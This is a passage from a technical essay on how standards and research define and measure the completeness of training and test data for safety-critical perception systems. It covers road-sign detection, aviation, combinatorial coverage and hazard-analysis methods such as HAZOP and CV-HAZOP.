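Abbaspour and colleagues fill in the numbers themselves. One of their requirements is for at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. They expect reviewers to make sure that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the operating domain, but they give no calculation. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures 10,000 images in under six minutes, so footage from a single drive down a sunny street could meet the requirement if fully annotated.

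Another of their requirements allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden in any sample. This checks that annotators respect the limit, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass. Both requirements are precise and easy to verify, but neither establishes that the data cover what the vehicle will encounter.

ISO/PAS 8800 also does not fix the list $L$ of weather, lighting or road conditions that every dataset must cover. Each project derives its own list from the input space and the safety analyses, and Hawkins's six features are one example.

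The standard also contains no test for whether a countermeasure is sufficient. A team can specify a countermeasure by adding 50 synthetic images of rain or by spending a winter recording real rain in Scotland. A reviewer has to judge from the project's own argument whether either one has reduced the risk enough.

ISO's decision not to set a universal number of images is defensible, because any such number would be too high for some components and far too low for others. But without one, two manufacturers could follow the same clause and end up with very different amounts of evidence.

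This may change in the revision. On 10 February 2026, ISO decided to revise the specification. On 16 March it abandoned a planned second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would also have been a publicly available specification. The work has since moved to the full International Standards described earlier. In June, ISO began a separate project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). It is planned as a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

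A project led jointly by Chinese and American experts aims to be more quantitative, and it also covers dataset development. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster CRI, criticises current standards for offering only general principles. Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute describes a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. If sign detection received a hundredth of that allowance, it could cause at most one failure per million hours. Someone would still have to work out how many images, and of what, could support such a figure.

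### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets legal requirements for the data of high-risk AI systems trained with data. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such qualification. It required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no team could have achieved for an open environment. In the final wording, legislators also gave up the demand for absolute completeness.

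However, "to the best extent possible" refers to what a developer can achieve, and a safety engineer needs to know whether the resulting data are good enough. If only 40 usable images of a rare hazard exist, a team that finds all 40 may have done its best and still have too few to train a safe detector. The Act partly addresses this problem through separate requirements on risk management, accuracy and robustness. Article 10 also requires developers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and to consider how to address them.

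Under the Act, completeness is relative to the intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A provider can therefore make completeness easier to reach by narrowing the purpose, just as a vehicle maker can exclude fog from the operational design domain. This is legitimate if the system does not operate in fog. Article 10 guards against some mismatches by requiring the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. That requirement alone means a provider would need to explain using a dataset of German roads for a vehicle in another country.

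These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to a road-sign detector. Vehicles and aircraft already have their own approval systems, and for these the Act only obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those systems.

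### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more specific guidance than the AI Act. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean the planned activities that show a learned component meets its requirements. The applicant, usually the company seeking approval, defines the operational design domain through parameters and their ranges. The applicant then writes data quality requirements, including completeness, representativeness and independence between datasets, and verifies the data against them.

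EASA defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, where the data quality requirements specify what counts as sufficient. It defines a dataset as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the actual inputs in the intended application. Under the first definition, the applicant must still judge what is sufficient, but has to write that judgement down where an authority can challenge it.

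The paper also suggests that the applicant check completeness by dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and counting the data points in each. For a runway detector, one box might hold approaches at dusk in light rain, seen from two to three kilometres away. EASA leaves the size of the boxes to the applicant, and that choice has a large effect on the result. If the boxes were ten kilometres deep, a handful of distant images could count as coverage of the last kilometre before landing.

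The concept paper is guidance and not yet a binding rule. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which builds on this work.

### General data standards

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. ISO published the first four parts in 2024 and a fifth, on governance, in 2025. Part 2 has measures for many data characteristics and treats completeness and representativeness as separate ones. Several of the completeness measures are simple ratios, such as

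$$\text{label completeness} = \frac{\text{samples with a label}}{\text{samples that should have one}}.$$

If all 52,000 road-sign images have labels, the score is 100%, even if none of them shows rain. This measure is useful for finding blanks in the records, but it can't detect missing weather conditions. The series provides measures and management processes, and each organisation sets its own targets.

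SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026) covers all data in safety-related systems, from railway layouts to medical images. It defines completeness as having "nothing missing or lost", and what counts as a loss depends on the intended use. Completeness is one of 24 properties in SCSC's non-exhaustive list. A recent addition is the "Goldilocks" property, which means having neither too much data nor too little. SCSC illustrates it with a failed transmitter that filled a data link with random noise. The receivers' error checks could handle occasional mistakes, but under constant noise several false messages a second looked valid, with potentially lethal results.

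SCSC deals more directly with absent data than the other rules do. To claim conformance, a team must plan for missing and hidden data, assess their impact and analyse any unintended behaviour they could cause. It must also produce a "missing and hidden data resilience report", consider measures against unknowns in the data, and justify any data safety requirement that it meets only partly or not at all. Confidence in the evidence should be proportionate to how much the data contributes to risk, so a gap in the stop-sign images would need closer scrutiny than one in the parking-sign images.

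These mandatory objectives apply to data in general. The material on machine learning and rare events is in Volume 2 of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), which is informative, so a team can claim conformance without following its advice.

### Complete relative to what

Under all of these rules, the organisation that builds or uses the system writes most of the reference it then judges its data against. The rules differ more in what that reference must contain and what the organisation must show to others.

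| Rule | Completeness is relative to | Who sets the reference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Listed ways in which inputs vary | The development team | Justification report and data validation results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | The project team | Dataset requirements, safety analyses and outputs of each lifecycle phase |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Intended purpose, "to the best extent possible" | The provider | Technical documentation on the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
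| EASA concept paper | Operational design domain, as the data quality requirements specify | The applicant, subject to EASA's review | Results of data verification, such as counts per box |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Expected values, records and labels | The organisation using the data | Measurements against its own targets |
| SCSC guidance | Intended use | The team, with its stakeholders | Report on missing and hidden data, and a record of remaining risks |

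## Completeness relative to a list of attributes

Data Requirement 5 in the road-sign example requires samples of every viable combination of six features. A team can check a requirement like this by counting samples, but it first has to decide which attributes to list, where one level of an attribute ends and the next begins, how many samples are enough, and which combinations can occur.

### The definition

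Suppose the list has $m$ attributes and attribute $i$ has $\ell_i$ levels. There are then $\ell_1 \times \ell_2 \times \cdots \times \ell_m$ cells. Completeness requires every feasible cell $c$ to hold at least $k$ samples, which is the condition $n_c \ge k$ given earlier.

If some cells fall short, the share of feasible cells that reach $k$ measures how close the dataset is. This share is its coverage.

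The minimum number of images can differ between cells. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) let experts give each level a weight, and a cell's minimum is the product of its weights. If heavy rain and darkness each have weight 3 and every other level has weight 1, a cell with both needs nine images and a cell with only one needs three.

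Whether a dataset counts as complete depends heavily on these choices. For example, a set of 100 images might contain 60 of dry days, 25 of wet days, 14 of dry nights and one of a wet night.

| Choice | Verdict on the same 100 images |
|---|---|
| Rain and light, $k = 1$ | Complete |
| Rain and light, $k = 10$ | Incomplete: one wet night |
| Rain only, $k = 10$ | Complete: 74 dry, 26 wet |
| Rain, light and glare (yes or no), $k = 1$ | Incomplete: one wet-night image can't show both levels of glare |
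| Rain and light, wet nights excluded, $k = 10$ | Complete |

Dropping an attribute, merging levels, lowering $k$ or excluding cells can make an incomplete dataset complete, but never the reverse. For example, a list with one attribute at one level has a single cell, so any $k$ images form a complete dataset. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a claim that a dataset is complete unless the team also states these choices and its reasons for them.

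The boundaries between levels are the easiest choice to overlook. When a team divides a continuous quantity into levels, Hawkins and colleagues advise it to justify the levels it uses. In the road-sign list, the levels of obscuration are none, 10% and 50%, so a sign that is 30% hidden is halfway between two levels. If the team puts everything from 30% upwards in the 50% level, it could fill that level with signs that are 35% hidden and include none that are half hidden. The levels of rain have names but no rates, so the team has even more freedom in deciding what counts as each level.

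An aviation example shows how much these choices can change a real coverage figure. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) measures the coverage of 1.97 million rows of simulated data for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 levels respectively gives 55,296,000 cells.

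Stefani and colleagues then reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one level each, which left 192,000 cells. The data filled 6,455 of these, or 3.36%. Because the other aircraft flew level in every scenario, the same data could have filled at most $6{,}455 \times 9 = 58{,}095$ of the original cells, about 0.1%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from removing vertical speed, which the simulations never varied.

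They also removed cells that they judged irrelevant to a collision. Six seconds before the closest approach, for instance, an aircraft more than 420 feet above or below the other can't close the gap in time, even at its maximum vertical speed. This left 76,416 cells, and coverage fell to 2.62% because the removed cells included more than two thirds of the filled ones.

The argument from vertical speed is sound for an intruder in level flight. However, Stefani and colleagues also excluded the feasible case of aircraft that are already moving apart. They consider it non-critical, but a wrong instruction to reverse direction could still bring the two aircraft together.

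### Counting the road-sign cells

The 16,856-cell grid in AMLAS combines 43 sign classes with time of day, weather and occlusion. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical systematic check that finds no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and expect the team to identify the empty areas and give evidence that these don't undermine the assurance of the system.

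The 52,000 images from the BSI example would average about three per cell of this grid. If each image fell into a cell at random, with all cells equally likely, about 770 cells would still be empty. Real driving conditions are much less evenly distributed, since snow at noon is rarer than clear weather at noon.

This grid also has a gap that counting would not reveal. It treats weather as a single attribute with seven levels: clear, light rain, heavy rain, light fog, heavy fog, light snow and heavy snow. It has no cell for heavy rain in heavy fog, so the dataset can be complete without an image of that combination. The BSI list makes rain and fog separate attributes, which gives 16 combinations of the two.

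The BSI list has $4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ cells, so the 52,000 images would average about 30 per cell. But Hawkins explains completeness as the presence of the features in the samples "for all classes", and with 43 classes there are up to 74,304 cells. At least 22,304 of them must be empty, whichever images the team chooses.

Restricting the claim to stop signs still leaves too few images to fill every cell. If every class has the same number of images, as required for balance, there are about 1,209 stop signs for 1,728 cells.

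The word "viable" in the requirement could reduce the number of cells the dataset must cover, depending on how the team reads it. If glare means sunlight, glare in the dark is impossible, and removing it leaves 1,296 cells. Across 43 classes that is 55,728, still more than the number of images. If the team also rules out glare in the highest levels of rain and fog, 918 cells remain, or 39,474 across all classes, and the dataset could in principle be complete. But low sun does sometimes shine through heavy rain under broken cloud, and a camera could easily miss a sign in those conditions, so this second exclusion would remove some of the cells that matter most.

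The validation Hawkins describes is much less demanding than the requirement. The team analyses how the features are distributed, but Hawkins reports no count of combinations.

Counting levels separately can hide almost any gap. Suppose the dataset consisted of four kinds of scene, with 13,000 images of each:

| Rain | Fog | Glare angle | Light | Obscuration | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | normal | none | none |
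| low | low | 0 | bright | 10% | minor |
| medium | medium | 30 | dark | 50% | severe |
| high | high | 60 | normal | none | none |

All 21 levels appear at least 13,000 times, but only four of the 1,728 possible combinations of levels occur. The detector's data would include no examples of heavy rain without heavy fog.

A more sophisticated check on each attribute has the same weakness. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compare the distribution of each operating parameter with a target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. If the targets were the proportions in the table above, the four-scene dataset would score zero on every attribute. Stefani and colleagues avoid this problem by using the comparison only to test representativeness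 and requiring a separate check of combinations afterwards.

### Pairs and triples

When there are too many cells to fill, the usual fallback is to require only that the data include every combination of values for any $t$ attributes, where $t$ is small. Software testers call this $t$-way combinatorial coverage. Cheng and colleagues call it projection coverage because it ignores all but the selected attributes.

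The saving is enormous. In their example of 20 attributes with three levels each, there are 3,486,784,401 cells but only $190 \times 9 = 1{,}710$ pairs of levels. There are $1{,}140 \times 27 = 30{,}780$ triples. (The paper gives 10,260, apparently by counting nine combinations for each set of three attributes when there are 27.)

The road-sign list has 15 pairs of attributes. Three of them join two four-level attributes, nine join a four-level attribute to a three-level one, and three join two three-level attributes, so the number of pairs of levels is

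$$3 \times 16 + 9 \times 12 + 3 \times 9 = 183.$$

Adding the 43 sign classes as a seventh attribute raises this to 1,086, which 52,000 images could cover many times over.

A single image covers 15 of the 183 pairs. Covering all of them takes at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 16 combinations. A carefully chosen set of 25 images is enough. Such a set would have 100% pairwise coverage but leave at least 1,703 of the 1,728 cells empty.

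Pairwise coverage can therefore miss any problem that needs three conditions together. The data might contain heavy fog in the dark, heavy fog with a half-hidden sign, and a half-hidden sign in the dark, but never all three at once. Hawkins reports that the road-sign team added a similar combination, obscured signs in fog and low light, to its verification data after discussions with domain experts, because people or earlier autonomous systems had found such conditions difficult. Three-way coverage would require the missing combination, but the data would have to cover 847 triples.

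*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) defines a "maximal uncovered pattern" as the most general combination of attribute values with too few samples. If the road-sign data had no heavy rain in the dark, the team would report that one pair instead of listing the 144 cells that contain it. A reviewer could then discuss the gap in terms a driver would recognise.

The case for stopping at pairs comes from ordinary software, where nearly all failures involve interactions among a small number of components. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep learning systems, describes the corresponding assumption for models, that most failures involve only a few disturbances of the input. This is plausible for a detector that fails in fog at any time of day, but less so for one that fails only when moderate rain, dim light and partial obscuration combine, each removing some of the contrast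 it needs.

Stefani and colleagues report that EASA expects pairwise coverage of operating parameters, but its guidance doesn't specify a metric or how much coverage is enough.

### Whether coverage predicts failure

Experiments on recombination give some support to pairwise coverage. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained robots on instructions made up of several subtasks and tested them on new combinations. With small training sets, the robots did poorly on the new combinations even though every subtask value had appeared at least once in training. Pairwise coverage helped explain success beyond the effect of training-set size. When demonstrations were scarce, concentrating them on a small set of well-chosen combinations worked better than spreading them over every combination.

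That last result is encouraging for a road-sign team that can't fill all 74,304 cells. But a robot carries out its subtasks one after another, whereas rain, darkness and dirt all affect the same pixels. When conditions interact this directly, covering pairs of them may not be enough.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, distinguished the number of combinations from the number of images. They trained image networks from scratch on simple pictures with two labelled attributes, such as the colour and identity of a digit. When each attribute had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, accuracy was near 100% on those six, but digit recognition fell by around 78% on the other three.

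They then trained on only three of the nine combinations and quadrupled the number of images. Accuracy on the missing combinations remained 60–80% below accuracy on the familiar ones. This shows that adding images can do little to make up for a lack of variety, although the test was severe because each value of one attribute always appeared with the same value of the other.

Raising the share of combinations in training helped much more. When training included 25–75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest reached 60–80%, and above 75% it passed 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations. Pretrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch but still improved with more combinations.

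The experiment has only two attributes, so covering every pair of values means filling every cell. It therefore can't show whether covering pairs is enough when there are six attributes, and the 75% figure is not a target for road signs. Uselis and colleagues suspect that more attributes would make the task harder.

A model also does not necessarily learn a combination that is present in the data. In conventional software, one test with the right combination of inputs is often enough to expose a fault, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, so a single example may have no effect on it. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms on one public dataset, they varied how unevenly the combinations occurred. Greater unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.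 A coverage figure with $k = 1$ does not measure this unevenness or its effects.

### Comparing test data with training data

Coverage of all possible combinations is not the only useful figure. A team may also want to know how many of the combinations in its test data were absent from training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for comparing datasets in this way, now known as set difference combinatorial coverage. If $T_t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations in the test data and $D_t$ the set in the development data, it is

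$$\frac{|T_t \setminus D_t|}{|T_t|},$$

where the numerator counts combinations that appear in the test data but not in the development data. Suppose the road-sign test images contain 150 of the 183 pairs and 12 of those never occur in development. The measure is then $12/150$, or 8%. Zero means that the test contains no new pairs, and 100% means that all its pairs are new. Swapping the two datasets gives a different number, the share of development pairs that the test never exercises.

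In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. Their list had four attributes: the digit, whether it belongs to a group of digits with closed loops, how much ink it has, and its position in a map of image similarity that a second network had learned. The table gives their results with $t = 2$.

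| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

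At any given rotation, images with a new pair were harder, so the measure can help identify difficult test cases. But it was almost no use for predicting the drop in accuracy across rotations. Accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of test pairs absent from training stayed between 5% and 10%. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the reverse measure, which rose steadily.

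When the images were rotated by 90°, 6,848 of the 10,000 contained no new pair, and the network got only 21% of those right. Rotation was not on the list of attributes, and only the similarity map responded to it. When Cody and colleagues left the map out, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. Coverage is therefore useful only if the list includes the right attributes, and measuring it does not identify which attributes those are.

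The measure also does not reflect how many images each missing combination affects. In a second experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained only at 15° with one trained at 0°, 15° and 30°, and tested both at 30°, 45° and 60°. The share of new pairs barely changed, from 7.8% to 7.0%, but the number of test images with a new pair fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. Better coverage may have contributed, but the second network was also trained on more images (12,000 rather than 9,000) and on one of the three test rotations, 30°.

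Collecting images specifically to fill gaps was less successful. When Cody and colleagues continued training the upright-digit network on rotated images that each contained new pairs, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling more widely from the regions around the gaps did help. A later paper, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), describes the usefulness of combinatorial coverage as "highly dataset-dependent".

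### Evidence that an empty cell does not matter

AMLAS allows gaps if the team can show that they are harmless, and an experiment with toy vehicles suggests how a team might do so. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used photographs of six kinds of vehicle from six angles, giving 36 combinations, or cells. They held back six cells, in which each vehicle and each angle appeared once, and trained networks on increasing shares of the other 30. The total number of training images stayed the same, so more cells meant fewer images in each.

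Accuracy on the held-back cells rose substantially as the training images covered more of the grid, and accuracy on familiar cells fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern in other datasets, including 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models. A road-sign team with a fixed budget would also face this trade-off, because images of rare combinations would replace images taken in ordinary daylight, when the vehicle does most of its driving.

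The team could hold back cells in the same way, for example by removing all images of half-hidden signs in heavy rain from the development data, retraining the detector, and testing it on those images. If the detector still reached the required average precision of 0.90, the team would have some evidence that it can work under a missing combination of familiar conditions. Repeating this for many cells would show which kinds of gap are harmless.

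The test works only for cells that contain images, and the empty cells are unlikely to be representative of the grid. Hawkins and colleagues observe that difficult conditions seldom occur together in data from normal operation, so the empty cells will tend to be harder than the ones the team can hold back.

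## Completeness relative to a list of hazards

Besides listing the attributes by which pictures can differ, safety engineers can list what could go wrong and check whether the data contain the circumstances that would cause it. If the road-sign team fills all 1,728 cells of its grid with photographs of stop signs, the dataset is complete relative to the attributes but may contain no red advertising boards. Hawkins mentions advertising boards and trees as objects that a detector could mistake for a stop sign. A vehicle that brakes for such an object may cause a rear-end collision. None of the five data requirements in the example calls for pictures of these objects.

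Another team might list three hazards and collect 200 examples each of advertising boards, stop signs behind hedges and stop signs on side roads, all at noon in dry weather. Its data would cover the hazard list but leave most of the attribute grid empty.

### Triggering conditions

A team can photograph triggering conditions even if the collisions they might cause have never happened. A triggering condition is a circumstance in operation that exposes a weakness of the system and can lead to harm. Low sun behind a stop sign is a triggering condition if the detector performs poorly in backlight. ISO 21448, the standard for systems that are dangerous without any malfunction, calls the weakness a functional insufficiency.

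The standard divides scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and not hazardous. Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones using methods such as long test drives.

Only known triggering conditions can go on a list. If $K$ is that list and $n_t$ is the number of samples that show condition $t$, the data cover the list when

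$$n_t \ge k_t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } K,$$

where the minimum $k_t$ can be higher for conditions that could cause worse harm. Unlike the cells of a grid, these conditions can overlap, so one picture may count towards several. Some need a video sequence, and others need pictures with no stop sign at all.

A condition can be covered and still be hazardous. Hawkins's team added increasing amounts of haze to its images to imitate fog, and the chosen model kept the required average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Thicker haze is therefore a known hazardous scenario for this detector. Adding more images of fog would raise $n_t$, but the scenario would stay hazardous unless the detector improved. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

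### From a guide word to a data requirement

HAZOP ("hazard and operability") is a structured way to build a hazard list that dates from the chemical industry of the early 1970s. People from several disciplines take a part of the system, choose one of its parameters and combine it with short guide words that suggest a deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the guide words "too much". It also notes that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle, so engineers have to adapt the method.

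The three kinds of failure in the BSI example (missed, false and misplaced signs) fit the first three guide words below, although the example doesn't include a HAZOP. The fourth row adds a failure in timing.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The detector misses a stop sign | The vehicle enters a junction at speed | Signs that are hard to see |
| Other than | It reports an advertising board as a stop sign | Another car hits the vehicle from behind | Similar-looking objects with no stop sign |
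| Where else | It places an exit road's sign on the main road | The vehicle brakes abruptly on a motorway | Signs on roads the vehicle isn't taking |
| Late | It finds the sign only at 30 metres | A fast vehicle stops past the line | Video of whole approaches |

The "where else" row leads to a data requirement in six steps:

1. Take the detector's report of a stop sign as the part, and the sign's position as the parameter.
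2. Apply the guide word. The detector finds a real sign but puts it in the wrong place.
3. Follow the error to a harm. A vehicle staying on the motorway brakes for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it, and the car behind runs into it.
4. Look for a scene that could trigger the error. One candidate is an exit road that leaves at a shallow angle, so that its sign stands close to the main carriageway.
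5. Identify the safety requirement at stake, which is that the detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
6. Write the data requirement. The development and verification data must each contain at least $k$ approaches to such an exit, starting 80 metres from the sign, with the sign's measured position and the road it applies to.

The existing labels may not be precise enough for the last step, because Data Requirement 3 only requires a box that contains the whole sign. Suppose the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and the sign is 75 centimetres across. At 80 metres, the sign is about 16 pixels wide. If the team estimates distance from the width of the box, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about five metres, more than four times the tolerance. Hawkins says that the team must calculate distances from the video to justify its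 precision threshold, but the example has no data requirement for measured positions.

HAZOP doesn't supply a value for $k$, and its results depend on who takes part. Analysts can also apply guide words directly to a dataset, as Abbaspour and colleagues suggest. Using "no", for example, they might notice that the dataset has no pedestrians at night. This finds gaps more quickly, but they still have to work out what harm each gap could cause.

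### Fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining HAZOP with three other methods.

A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For the vehicle to enter a junction at speed, the detector has to miss the stop sign and the vehicle's other sources of information have to fail to make up for it. If a reliable map marks every stop sign, a shortage of rainy pictures matters less. The team can also use fault trees to calculate risk, but only for harms it has already identified. Dataset gaps are awkward to include in those calculations because a missing picture, unlike a chip, has no failure rate. The team would need to know how often heavy rain occurs and how often the detector fails in it, and it can't measure the latter without pictures of heavy rain.

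Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from individual failures to their effects. A team applying it to dataset creation might find that a labeller could draw a box around only the visible half of a sign. The method produces detailed, ranked lists of such faults, but it can miss interactions between them. For example, the recording cars may go out on few wet days, and a filter may discard blurred pictures. Each loss might seem tolerable alone, but if most blurred pictures come from wet days, the two together could leave the dataset with almost no pictures of heavy rain.

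System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding unsafe control actions, including those that occur when every component works as designed. This makes it suitable for analysing the loop in which many companies collect pictures from vehicles in use, correct the labels and retrain the model. If the vehicles send back only pictures about which the detector is uncertain, the dataset grows without including the signs that the detector misses with high confidence. STPA can reveal this kind of problem, but it requires expertise and generates many scenarios that are hard to prioritise.

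### The CV-HAZOP list

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the HAZOP method to a generic vision system and published a list of conditions that make computer vision difficult. They followed information from light sources, through the air and off objects, to the camera and the algorithm. They identified seven "locations" with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the air. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words produced 884 combinations.

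Several contributors worked through each location separately and then compared their results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the result was 947 entries. According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year.

Six experts tried out the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images. They judged 289 entries relevant and searched three well-known test datasets for at least one example of each.

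| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 (12%) |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 (20%) |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 (26%) |

The hazards were real difficulties for the software. Six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole images. However, the KITTI results were erratic because much of the reference data was missing. A laser scanner had measured the true distances, and reflections and dark surfaces interfere with lasers too. The scanner supplied distances for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the marked areas. The images needed to cover a hazard list may therefore be the hardest to label correctly.

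Analysts also interpreted the same generic entry in considerably different ways. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) replaced the generic entries with 117 specific ones for stereo vision. They found 48 of these in at least one of five groups of datasets, and 50 in none. The missing conditions included a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera and a cloud of small leaves.

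KITTI's score fell from 26% on the first list to 12% on the second, although the second analysis also included a newer set of KITTI images. The second analysis had merged duplicate entries and required each hazard to affect a large enough area with valid reference data. Hazard coverage thus depends on how analysts word and apply the list, much as attribute coverage depends on where they draw the boundaries between levels.

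*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the list had grown to 1,470 entries and that a version for laser sensors was in preparation. Zendel's group had also used the list to build WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes from around the world, and its much larger successor, WildDash 2. The accompanying benchmark measures how much each hazard reduces an algorithm's performance. It also includes pictures from outside the task, such as one of an aquarium, for which the algorithm should report that its result is invalid.

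Other researchers have used the list mainly to choose tests. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends it for this purpose. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) kept 954 entries as safety-related changes to an image, but tested only eight transformations. Testing combinations of entries across the full list would be much harder. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of a combinatorial explosion, and 1,470 entries already give 1,079,715 pairs.

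Zendel explains that "hazard" in CV-HAZOP mostly refers to a loss of sensor data quality, whereas classical safety hazards can injure or kill people. The list does not rank entries by harm, so glare on a shop window counts as much as glare on a stop sign. It is best understood as a catalogue of possible triggering conditions, and a team still has to work out how its own system might respond to each one.

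*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) extends the approach to weaknesses specific to AI. It proposes that a safety case should systematically show that each listed concern is absent, and applies the idea to a driverless regional train.

### The Qualcomm framework

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm set out to turn the data clause of ISO/PAS 8800 into requirements that a team can check. Besides the 10,000-image minimum and the 70% limit on hidden pedestrians, their sample requirements include a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames. They don't derive any of these numbers from a hazard.

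The 70% limit may even work against safety. A child behind a parked car with only her head showing is more than 70% hidden, so the requirement excludes her picture. The exclusion could have a good reason, such as that someone barely visible is hard to outline. But a requirement derived from the danger of hitting the child would set a minimum number of such pictures.

Abbaspour and colleagues come closer to a hazard in their example about shadows. They start from the known tendency of vision systems to mistake shadows for obstacles, and they propose adding synthetic shadow scenes to the test data. Later, however, they describe the danger as pedestrians hidden by high-contrast lighting. Failing to see a person in shadow is a different failure from braking for a shadow. The two require different test scenes, with people in shadow to test for missed pedestrians and empty shadows to test for unnecessary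 braking.

In their paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues start from a harm in which the system misclassifies a nearby road as the motorway, the driver accepts its offer to steer, and the car leaves its lane and collides with something. From this they derive nine requirements for the component that recognises the road. One requires at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, so the limit on false classifications is far stricter.

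None of the nine requirements specifies which pictures the team needs. The obvious data requirement is many kilometres of motorway-like roads near real motorways. Together, the two papers contain most of the steps from a harm to a checkable dataset, but Abbaspour and colleagues don't work through any example from beginning to end.

### Priority by harm and its limits

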